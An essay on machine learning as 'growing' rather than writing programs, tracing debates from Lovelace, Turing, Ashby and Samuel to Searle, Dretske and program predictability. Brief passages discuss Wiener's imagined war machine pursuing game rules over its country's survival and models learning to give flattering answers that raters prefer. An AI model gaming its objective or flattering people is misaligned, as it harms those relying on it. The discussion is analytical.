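# Growing programs through learning instead of writing them: the case for and against machine learning as a route to minds

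## Written programs and learned programs

In machine learning, people write a procedure for learning, and running that procedure on data produces the program that performs the task. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT are all made this way.

An algorithm is a list of steps definite enough to carry out without judgement, such as the school method of long division. A program is an algorithm in a form that a computer can run. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos explains in *Prologue to The Master Algorithm* that traditionally the only way to get a computer to do anything was to write the algorithm down in full detail. Whoever wrote a payroll program knew why the line that subtracts tax comes after the line that adds up the hours. A large program has many authors, and perhaps none of them knows all of it, but each line had someone who could explain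 it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of a food delivery app. The app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

In machine learning, people write a learning algorithm, which produces another program, the learned program, that does the driving or the translating. Domingos calls learning algorithms "artifacts that design other artifacts". He also writes that computers now program themselves, which goes too far, since people wrote the learning algorithm and chose what it would learn from. His example of the self-driving car is more exact. A learning algorithm learned to drive from what human drivers did, without any engineer writing out the steps for getting from one place to another.

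### A temperature converter, made twice

A programmer who knows the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit writes F = 1.8C + 32. The 1.8 is there because one Celsius degree spans 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, and the 32 is there because water freezes at 32 on the Fahrenheit scale.

Someone who does not know the rule but owns two thermometers can have a computer find it. She assumes the rule has the form F = wC + b and leaves w and b unspecified. Then she collects readings that pair 0 °C with 32 °F, 10 with 50, 20 with 68 and 30 with 86. The learning algorithm starts from arbitrary values, say w = 0 and b = 0, which predict 0 °F for every reading. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are, commonly the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the predictions and the true readings. Here the gaps are 32, 50, 68 and 86, so the loss is 3,886.

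The learning algorithm repeatedly changes w and b a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. The loss on these readings is zero at w = 1.8 and b = 32, compared with 6 for the traveller's shortcut of doubling the Celsius figure and adding 30. With enough repetitions, the algorithm can get as close to 1.8 and 32 as we like. Real thermometers err slightly, so with real readings it would settle near those values.

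The result is the same program that the programmer wrote by hand. Yet the learning algorithm contains nothing specific to temperature. Given pairs of distances in kilometres and miles, the same code would produce roughly 0.62 and 0.

The learned program also works for temperatures that were not among the readings. For 37 °C, it gives 98.6 °F. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this generalisation, the ability to make correct predictions on previously unseen data. Generalisation is the purpose of training, because a stored list of the four readings would also have a loss of zero but could not convert 37 °C. A program that matches its training data closely but does badly on new cases has overfitted. The converter avoids overfitting because its maker chose a straight line and the true relation is also a straight line. If she had allowed any curve, countless curves would have passed through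 her four points but given different results for 37 °C.

Anyone can read this learned program at a glance. The converter is a linear regression model, and Google rates most such models as highly interpretable because a person need only look at the weights, the usual name for adjustable numbers such as w. So learning alone does not make a program opaque, and the argument that nobody can follow a program because nobody wrote it is incomplete.

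### From two numbers to billions

Neural networks, the kind of program that learning now produces, fill the gap. A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Much like the converter, each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns anything negative into zero, and passes the result to neurons in the next layer. The nonlinear function lets the network represent relations far more complicated than a straight line, because without it all the layers together would be equivalent to one large linear formula. The learning algorithm sets the weights and constants just as it set w and b, but current systems have billions or trillions of them, according to the essay Keep the Future Human.

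Length is part of the difficulty. A single modern language model has hundreds of billions of these numbers, enough to cover entire cities if printed, according to Jeffrey in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. But a long list can still be readable. A linear model with a million inputs has one weight for each, and a reader can look up any weight to see which input it multiplies and how strongly. The 1.8 in the converter also has a clear meaning, the number of Fahrenheit degrees per Celsius degree. A weight deep inside a network is harder to interpret because it multiplies the output of a neuron whose own role depends on thousands of other weights, and nobody assigned a role to any of them.

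In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic and an early leader in research on the inner workings of trained networks, compares neural networks with ordinary software. Software engineers begin with a goal or a design document, write source code that people can read, and then compile it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can barely read. Neural network developers begin with a training objective and go directly to the finished weights, with nothing like source code in between. The closest thing to a text that explains the program is the learning algorithm, which describes only how the weights were produced.

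Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that when a language model writes a poem on request, every word depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the exact values of millions or billions of weights. Nobody can tell what the poem will be by reading the training code.

### Training on text

Most of the argument today is about language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. No person needs to mark the answers, because the text already contains the next token. Gyges points out that text includes lines such as "73+37=110", and that a network that predicts such lines well must have some way of adding, since it could not memorise every possible sum. The cognitive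 scientist Sean Trott notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that language models' predictions are also sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, and even what a character in a story knows, although nobody explicitly trained the models for any of this.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. It learns partly by imitating example answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it produces attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the learning algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning, the developers define success but don't specify how to achieve it.

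Gyges calls a language model "glorified autocomplete", even after the training that follows pretraining. The description is accurate for pretraining and imitation, but it stretches the meaning of "autocomplete" for reinforcement learning, because a model that gets credit for a working program or a correct proof is no longer matching a given text.

### What people decide and what they leave open

The makers of a learned program still decide a great deal, and they face much the same kinds of decisions with the converter as with a language model.

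| | Temperature converter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the fixed layout of the calculation | A straight line with two open numbers | Usually a variant of the Transformer, a standard network design, with billions of weights |
| Loss: the measure of error that training lowers | Average squared gap in degrees | In pretraining, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the token that came next |
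| Data | Four pairs of readings | A vast body of text, then example answers and scored attempts |
| Training procedure | Gradient descent from zero, with a chosen step size | Gradient descent from random starting values, with a chosen step size and several stages |
| Left to the learning algorithm | The values 1.8 and 32 | The value of every weight |

Google calls the two sides of this division hyperparameters and parameters. Hyperparameters, such as the step size (or learning rate), are settings that people adjust between training runs, sometimes using an automatic tuning service. Parameters are the numbers set by training, and in most discussions of neural networks the word means the same thing as weights.

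Developers have less control over the data than a table can show. The woman with the thermometers saw every reading, but developers of a language model choose what Amodei calls "the broad type of data", and nobody reads all of it. They constantly influence the weights by changing one or more of the four ingredients and training again, but they don't ordinarily set a particular weight to, say, 0.031 and know why it should have that value.

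### "Grown, not built"

This division of labour is why Olah is, as Amodei wrote in April 2025, "fond of saying" that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Olah explained the comparison in November 2024, in an interview included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He described the architecture as a scaffold and the training objective as the light the network grows towards. The resulting system can write essays, translate and make sense of images, and nobody knows how to write a program directly for any of these tasks. Amodei adds that a gardener picks the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis. These choices roughly determine where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is unpredictable.

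Others have taken up the phrase, both people who make AI systems and people who fear where they lead. Jeffrey reports that Josh Batson, another researcher at Anthropic, uses it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who use it to argue that advanced AI would be lethally dangerous, called a chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". The *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrast AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". *Keep the Future Human* gives "crafted", "grown" and "found" as alternative verbs for the same process.

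Trott has used the metaphor himself and has mixed feelings about it. He thinks it is a concise way to convey that people create language models but lack the direct control they have over most technology. But it leaves out what people fail to understand, and why. He would rather say directly that engineers know what they trained a model to do and how they trained it, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

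Trott illustrates this with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its makers adjust it until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They have plausible guesses about why, but they cannot yet tell which levers make it go forward and which make it reverse. The example includes both of Trott's concerns, an ability nobody asked for and a mechanism nobody has traced. Calling a program "grown" does not by itself imply either.

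Networks also differ from plants in some ways. People wrote all the code that trains a network, or at least chose to run it, whereas no gardener wrote the genome of a seed. A network is also much easier to inspect than a plant. Anyone who has its weights can read each one exactly, copy the network, and run it on the same input as often as they like. Strictly, then, a "grown" program is just one that training produced and nobody wrote step by step. The term doesn't imply that the program is alive, and it applies to the temperature converter as much as to ChatGPT.

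### What "mind" means

Here, "mind" means a system with general abilities to understand, reason, learn and plan. A program that can only play chess is not a mind in this sense. Because the definition concerns what a system can do, tests of ability can count for or against a claim that a system is a mind.

Whether such a system would also have experiences, such as pleasure or pain, is a separate question. A system could in principle reason and plan very well and feel nothing, and an insect may feel something while planning very little. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, says in the same Lex Fridman Podcast transcript that language models have the command of language and the intelligence that people normally associate with consciousness, "perhaps erroneously". She adds that they differ from animals in structure, did not evolve, and may have nothing equivalent to a nervous system. She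 does not dismiss the idea that they could be conscious, but she does not claim to know whether they are.

Opacity is also separate from ability, since a program that no one can follow may still reason badly. Two questions about grown programs remain. The first is whether the people who make one can really be unable to follow it, when they wrote the learning algorithm and can read every weight. The second is whether growing a program is a good route to a mind.

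## Whether a machine can do more than its maker put into it

Long before anyone trained a neural network, people argued over whether a machine could go beyond its maker. The argument matters for grown programs because if a machine can do only what its maker put into it, the maker should be able to understand how it works, and it can have no ability that the maker did not already know how to give it.

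The objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes her as writing that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned the remark into an argument about machines in general, with two premises:

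1. A machine does only what someone orders it to do.
2. Whoever gives the order knows what he or she ordered.

It is supposed to follow that a machine originates nothing, because somebody had everything it produces in mind beforehand.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as the order. If the order is the list of instructions, both premises are plausible for a hand-written program, but a person can know every instruction without knowing the result. If the order is the result, the second premise is false of anyone who runs a calculation to find the answer. Lovelace's own notes include a scheme for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in several branches of mathematics. She knew how to order the calculation, but the point of running it would have been to get numbers nobody had yet worked out.

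Learning also casts doubt on the first premise. The woman with the two thermometers ordered her computer to lower a loss, not to multiply by 1.8. With different readings, it would have arrived at a different number.

Lovelace may have been describing only the Analytical Engine, not machines in general. The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote in 1949 that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns, and Turing agreed. On their reading, she had no evidence that the Engine could learn. Turing added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

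### Surprise and the child machine

Turing's first reply is that machines often surprise him, though he admits that the cause is often his own haste. For example, he assumes that the voltages at two points are equal, forgets that he assumed it, and is then surprised by the result of the experiment. This counts only weakly against the second premise, since even a simple device can surprise a careless person. Turing expects his critic to say that the surprise comes from a creative act in the observer, so the machine deserves no credit. He answers that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act, so the point favors neither side.

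Turing's explanation of why people find the objection convincing is better. He thinks they assume that a mind which has a fact also has all its consequences at once. Nobody's mind works like that, so a maker can still learn something new from a machine that only works out consequences. This is true of written programs too. Turing had a short one running at Manchester, and he defied anyone to predict its replies.

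Turing asks how anyone can be certain that their original work did not grow from something they were taught. If teaching a machine counts as telling it what to do, so does teaching a child, and then people originate nothing either.

Turing's more lasting reply is a proposal to build a thinking machine by writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a program able to pass as a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and therefore easy to program.

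Turing proposed that an experimenter build one child machine, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

Turing proposed teaching a child machine partly through rewards and punishments, which would make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, as reinforcement learning now does. He also saw the method's main limitation, which is that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it gets. He therefore wanted a second channel through which the teacher could give instructions in a language. He had experimented with one child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought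 his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. This bears directly on the second premise, because the teacher knows which lessons he gave but not what they produced in the pupil.

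A defender of Lovelace's objection can still say that the machine obeys its original program throughout. Turing himself raises this as a paradox, asking how learning can change the machine's rules if they describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He replies that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a time, and he offers the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The fixed rules correspond to what is now called the learning algorithm, and the temporary ones to the learned program. The first premise therefore holds, but only for the learning algorithm, and knowing that algorithm is not enough to predict what the machine will end up doing.

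In 1950 all this was a plan. Turing said openly that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind for his view.

### Where extra design could come from

Turing also recommended giving a learning machine a random element. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can work upwards from 51 or try numbers at random until one fits, as 81 does. He thought learning was a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Many behaviours would probably do so, so trying them at random may work better than going through them in order.

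The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control in animals and machines, argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952) that a machine can outplay its designer if it draws variations from a random source and keeps those that succeed. He had in mind an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can contain more design than its designer put in.

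A random source contributes no skill, since it produces bad ways of playing as readily as good ones. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, accepts this and builds on it. He calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles may also write a true equation, but will write a false one just as readily. With some mathematical training, the child stops writing the false ones. Ashby concludes that ideas are easy to produce and that intelligence consists in selecting among them.

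The critic then says that the machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby answers with the example of a telephone call. He knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and picks Green, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits, because 50,000 is about 2 to the power 15.6. A small selection has led to a much larger one. In the same way, a designer can choose a test of success and leave the machine to search a vast number of possibilities for one that passes.

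Ashby had built a device that worked like this, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, each with a needle. When the needles strayed from their central positions, the device changed the connections in the boxes until the needles were stable again. It drew on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby had decided that the needles should be stable, but he had not foreseen which combinations would make them so.

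The extra design comes from the tests, because each success or failure can give the machine information that its designer did not have. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the chapter that reprints the 1956 paper, summarizes the 1952 paper in its introduction and credits the finished machine to both its explicit designer and the environment that sends it information.

Ashby's point about the environment is convincing for a machine that deals with the outside world, such as one that learns how people play by playing against them. It is less clear for a chess machine that plays only against itself. Its designer supplied the rules, and nothing else reaches it from outside except random numbers. It can still outplay its designer, because it can work out consequences of the rules that the designer had no time to work out. Turing's point about consequences explains that gain better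 than Ashby's does.

The practical difficulty is time. Ashby considers a problem with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible values. Trying every combination would take 100 to the power 1,000 trials, which no machine could finish. If the solver can settle each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second. So the method depends on finding out which part of an attempt helped, and knowing only whether the whole attempt succeeded doesn't reveal that. Richard Friedberg's experiments at IBM in the late 1950s, which changed the instructions of small programs largely at random, made very slow progress.

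### A checkers program that outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked ahead a few moves, usually at least three, and further when captures were possible. It gave each position it reached a score, then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum, much like the temperature converter with more inputs:

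score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f was a feature that compared the two sides, such as how freely their pieces could move, and each w was a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and chose which ones to use and how much weight, positive or negative, to give each.

To adjust the weights, the program compared the score it had given the position at its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. Samuel reasoned that the later score was more reliable, because the further ahead the program looked, the less the score depended on the details of the formula. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in favour of the earlier position should have had more weight, and those that had counted against it should have had less. The program kept a running record of how often each feature had counted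 in the right direction and reset the weights from it. It moved any feature that kept coming last in this record to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the next feature in reserve.

Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had settled on a formula that small changes could not improve.

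Samuel's checkers program began a first series of 28 games with 16 arbitrary features, all weighted equally. It played extremely poorly in the first seven games. In the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. But the learning was unstable. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. After Samuel made several repairs, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a new series, lost 4 and drew 6. The program played a good middle game, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner.

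Samuel fixed one term, the piece advantage, himself because it defined the program's goal. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Without a fixed term, the program might have learned to score every position by the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so the two estimates would always have agreed and the program would have stopped learning.

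Samuel gave his program the rules, the goal, the list of features and the method of learning. He could not have given it the weights, since he did not know what they should be. He also looked for a way for the program to invent its own features but found none that worked.

The result disproves the claim that a program can't play better than its programmer, but it does not show that the program played very well. Samuel reported great improvement in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, but wrote that the program still could not outplay masters. He was harsher in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), where he wrote that players well below master level had learned to lead the later version into positions that it played very badly. He considered it "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign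 of merit in the procedure that the program had improved at all by copying expert games.

### The dispute of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, Ashby's field, took Samuel's program as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that people who believed this also tended to believe that a machine must always stay under its maker's control. Yet the checkers program beat its programmer, used tactics that nobody had foreseen, and learned how to weigh its strategy.

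Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who needs a minute to grasp what he sees will hit the wall before he brakes. Wiener also thought that when a machine learns, its designer loses an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. He wrote that if people use a machine they can't interrupt in time, they must make sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

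His most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win by those rules. In a less serious example, a machine programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learned that nobody was buying them.

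Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and apart from rare malfunctions produces nothing "which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. The dispute also reached the public. In a 1960 newspaper page reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, IBM's experts assured readers that electronic brains would not take over the world.

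Samuel was right that nothing in his program happened by magic. Each weight followed from the rules he had written, the features he had listed and the games the program had played. He could also see what it had learned, because the program frequently printed its 12 leading features. Wiener's remark about designers losing their understanding is an exaggeration in this case. So is his remark about speed, if applied to checkers, since the program took about 30 seconds over a move and Samuel could stop it whenever he liked.

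But a programmer can cause a result without foreseeing it, and Samuel's reply moves from claiming that programmers cause a machine's results to claiming that they foresee them. Samuel himself had to run his experiments to find out which features would come to the top. By allowing that machines can have subsidiary intentions, he also comes close to conceding Wiener's point. The war machine would derive all its plans from its makers' rules for winning, and it would be dangerous because it kept to those rules. The bottle factory could also ruin its owner without having a will of its own. Samuel's denial that machines have a will does count against another part of Wiener's article, which compares intelligent machines to slaves who come to dominate their masters.

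A machine can follow its rules at every step and still produce a result that nobody intended, and this implies nothing about human will. The choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion leaves out this possibility, which is the one that mattered.

Samuel's reply also fits his own kind of program better than the kind that has since become dominant. In 1959 he had distinguished two approaches. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which might lead to a general-purpose learning machine but seemed to him a long way off. The other was to build a system designed to learn only certain things, and he chose this because it could work at once. A programmer who writes 38 features by hand can claim that the program works in terms he gave it, but nobody gives a neural network such a list.

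Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. By 1981 computers had done much more good than harm, but most ran programs that people had written by hand, so their record provided little evidence about machines that learn.

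### Whose meaning a program's states carry

A machine may surprise its maker and outplay him, and still not understand anything it does. The philosopher John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes by following the rules, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese.

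Searle then argues that a computer running any program does what he does in the room, which is to handle symbols according to their shape. If doing that does not give him an understanding of Chinese, it cannot give a computer one either. The symbols have meaning only for the people who wrote the program and those who read the output. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He does not deny that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does.

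The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not know what any of the characters meant. His critics say this begs the question, because a second understanding might arise in his head without his being aware of it. Neither side has a test that would settle the matter. Searle allows that the room gives perfect answers, so examining them cannot prove him wrong. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar case against judging by answers alone, using an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table.

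On Searle's view, it makes no difference whether a program was written or trained. If the rulebook had come from training, he could still follow it by hand, multiplying and adding billions of weights, and he would learn no Chinese by doing so.

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, held that it makes all the difference. His account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) begins with indication. Tree rings indicate a tree's age because their number depends on it, whether or not anyone counts them. But a belief can be false, and tree rings can't be wrong about the age, so Dretske adds a function to get from indication to meaning. An internal state comes to mean that something is so when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

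One of Dretske's examples is a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. From then on, the brain state that monarchs produce makes the bird turn away from them, and it has this effect because it indicated monarchs while the bird was learning. Later the bird turns away from a viceroy, a similar-looking butterfly. The state's function is now to indicate monarchs, and here it fails, so the bird has made a mistake. On his account, the state's meaning belongs to the bird because what the state indicated explains what the bird now does, and nobody assigned that meaning.

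### A thermostat, a network and a copy

A thermostat program written by hand fails Dretske's condition. Suppose a programmer writes one that turns on the heating when a sensor reads below 18 °C. The reading indicates the temperature, but it controls the heating only because the programmer knew what it indicated and connected the two. A low reading means "too cold" to her and to the people in the house, but not to the thermostat. Lovelace's objection, applied to meaning, is therefore correct about this machine.

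Suppose a neural network controls the heating in an office block using many sensors, and gradient descent has trained it to keep the rooms comfortable at low cost. After training, one neuron is active whenever a window is open, and its activity turns the heating down. Nobody programmed the network to detect open windows. Training gave the neuron its influence over the heating because its activity went with open windows, which let the heat out. That seems to meet Dretske's requirement, and if so, the neuron's activity means "window open" for the network itself.

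One serious objection is that people chose the loss function, so the purpose behind the neuron's job is theirs. But a trainer also chooses when to feed a rat, and nobody concludes that what the rat learns belongs to the trainer. A stronger version of the objection is that the rat is hungry and the bird was sick, while nothing that happens in the office block is good or bad for the network. Dretske's own cases of learning involve animals with needs. Someone who thinks needs are essential can accept the rest of his account and still deny that the network means anything.

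The other objection is that training by itself does not determine what the neuron's activity means. In training, the neuron was active when a window was open and a cold draught reached a certain sensor. The two always happened together, so the activity could mean either. The same problem arises for the bird, whose brain state may mean "monarch" or only "orange and black wings", so it affects Dretske's theory in general, not only networks.

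A copy is harder for him to explain. Suppose someone prints out the trained network's weights and types them into a second computer. The copy responds to every input just as the original does, but it was never trained. If a system must do its own learning for its neurons to mean anything to it, then the original understands windows and the copy does not.

Dretske was willing to accept such verdicts. Donald Davidson had imagined lightning striking a swamp and forming, by chance, an exact duplicate of him, and Dretske agreed that this duplicate would have no mental states that represent anything, because it has no history. But a milder answer seems better for copied networks. The copied neuron still turns down the heating because the original neuron's activity went with open windows during training. The typist did not know what any of the weights was for, so the copy inherits that history with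 nothing added. If somebody had typed the same numbers by accident, the neuron would have no such history, and Dretske would have to say that it means nothing. If a programmer had worked out the same weights from her own knowledge of windows and heating, the neuron would be in the same position as the thermostat.

This matters in practice because developers train a language model once and then run copies of it on many computers. If copies did not inherit meaning, hardly any model that people use could have it.

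All four networks (the trained one, its copy, the accidental one and the one worked out by hand) control the heating equally well. Dretske's theory is therefore about whether a system understands in his sense, not about what it can do. The same is true of Searle's argument. Neither philosopher gives a reason to expect a learned program to fail a test of general ability.

### Language models

A language model trained only on text seems worse off than the office network, which has sensors. The model learns how the word "window" is used with other words, but it has no sensor data about windows. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this difficulty for older, rule-based systems in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), comparing it to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese.

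In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take up the question for neural networks, which work with lists of numbers, or vectors, where older systems used symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the one that matters here is reference, the connection between an internal state and the thing it is about. Drawing on theories like Dretske's, they require that the state carry information about the world and that the system's history of learning have given it the function of doing so.

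Mollo and Millière think that some language models meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people write much of it in response to the world. The function is harder to establish because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, and its states might have no function beyond that. They therefore give most weight to the later training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters prefer true answers, this training favours and preserves states because they track the facts. On this view, a model would not need a camera or a body to refer to things, and adding one would not guarantee reference.

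Their argument depends heavily on what the raters reward. Raters can be wrong, and they may prefer an answer that is confident or flattering. To that extent, training gives the model's states the function of tracking what raters like rather than what is true. Automatic checks avoid some of this, since a program that a model writes either passes its tests or does not, but such tests ground the model in facts about code, not about windows or butterflies. A second difficulty is that most of what a model represents probably took shape in pretraining, and it is not obvious that relatively brief later training can give all those states a new function.

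Most people who use the name of the mathematician Peano know almost nothing about him, but they still refer to him because they got the name from others in a chain of use that leads back to him. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model trained on people's writing may be part of the same kind of chain. Their account requires much less of the model than Dretske's does. If they are right, a model's words can be about Peano, but the model borrows the name's meaning from the community that uses it, as most people do.

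## What it means to be unable to follow a program

The computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in January 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, replied in Communications of the ACM, the magazine that had carried his article, that "we know exactly how deep learning works". Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Hill has in mind the operations, which are multiplications and additions that anyone can read in the code. Welsh presumably means that nobody can tell from those operations why a large model answers as it does. Both can be right, because following a program involves several abilities, and its maker may have some of them and lack others:

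- predicting the output for a given input without running the program
- saying in advance what the program will do across all inputs
- checking every step of a run
- explaining in a few words why the program works

Some of these inabilities hold in principle, so no amount of time or skill would remove them, and others hold only in practice. People also fail to follow programs because a company keeps the code secret or because they never learned to read code. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets those cases aside and considers only skilled people with full access. This section does the same, since the question is about the people who make the programs.

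### Predicting one output

A written program can be very short and still hard to predict. This one starts from a whole number and stops when it reaches 1:

```
n = 27
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    if n is odd, replace n with 3n + 1
```

From 27 the sequence runs 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94. It climbs to 9,232 at the 77th step and reaches 1 at the 111th, while 26 and 28 need only 10 and 18 steps. The program involves no machine learning, and the programmer knows what every line is for, but she would have to run it to find out that 27 takes so long.

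Some starting numbers are easy to predict without running the program. For example, 1,024 is the tenth power of 2, so ten halvings bring it to 1. Mathematicians have found no such shortcut for starting numbers in general since Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937, but they have not proved that none exists. As far as anyone knows, then, this program is unpredictable only in practice.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) called behaviour of this kind weakly emergent. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the system's parts, but people can derive it only by simulating the system's history step by step. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if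 two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells keeps changing for more than a thousand steps before it settles down.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Wilson's objection that a definition based on what people can derive describes only the limits of their knowledge, not the system itself. That may be a problem for a theory of emergence, but it isn't one here, because following a program is a matter of what people can know. The phrase "only by simulation" is a bigger problem, because it means that no shortcut exists, which is hard to establish. The 111 steps from 27 are weakly emergent only if there is no shortcut.

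Being unable to predict a single output of a neural network is often only a small handicap, because the maker can run the network and look. It is a bigger handicap for inputs that nobody has tried.

### Vouching for every input

Computers have tried every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ in the Collatz program, and all of them reach 1. If some larger number makes the program run forever, those tests could not have revealed it. Only a proof would settle the question, and nobody has found one.

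Turing proved in 1937 that no general method can determine even whether a program will stop. Suppose a tester could determine this for every program and every input. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, the contrary program runs for ever, and if it doesn't, the contrary program stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the tester cannot exist.

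The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an "if" line, which anyone can check by reading it.

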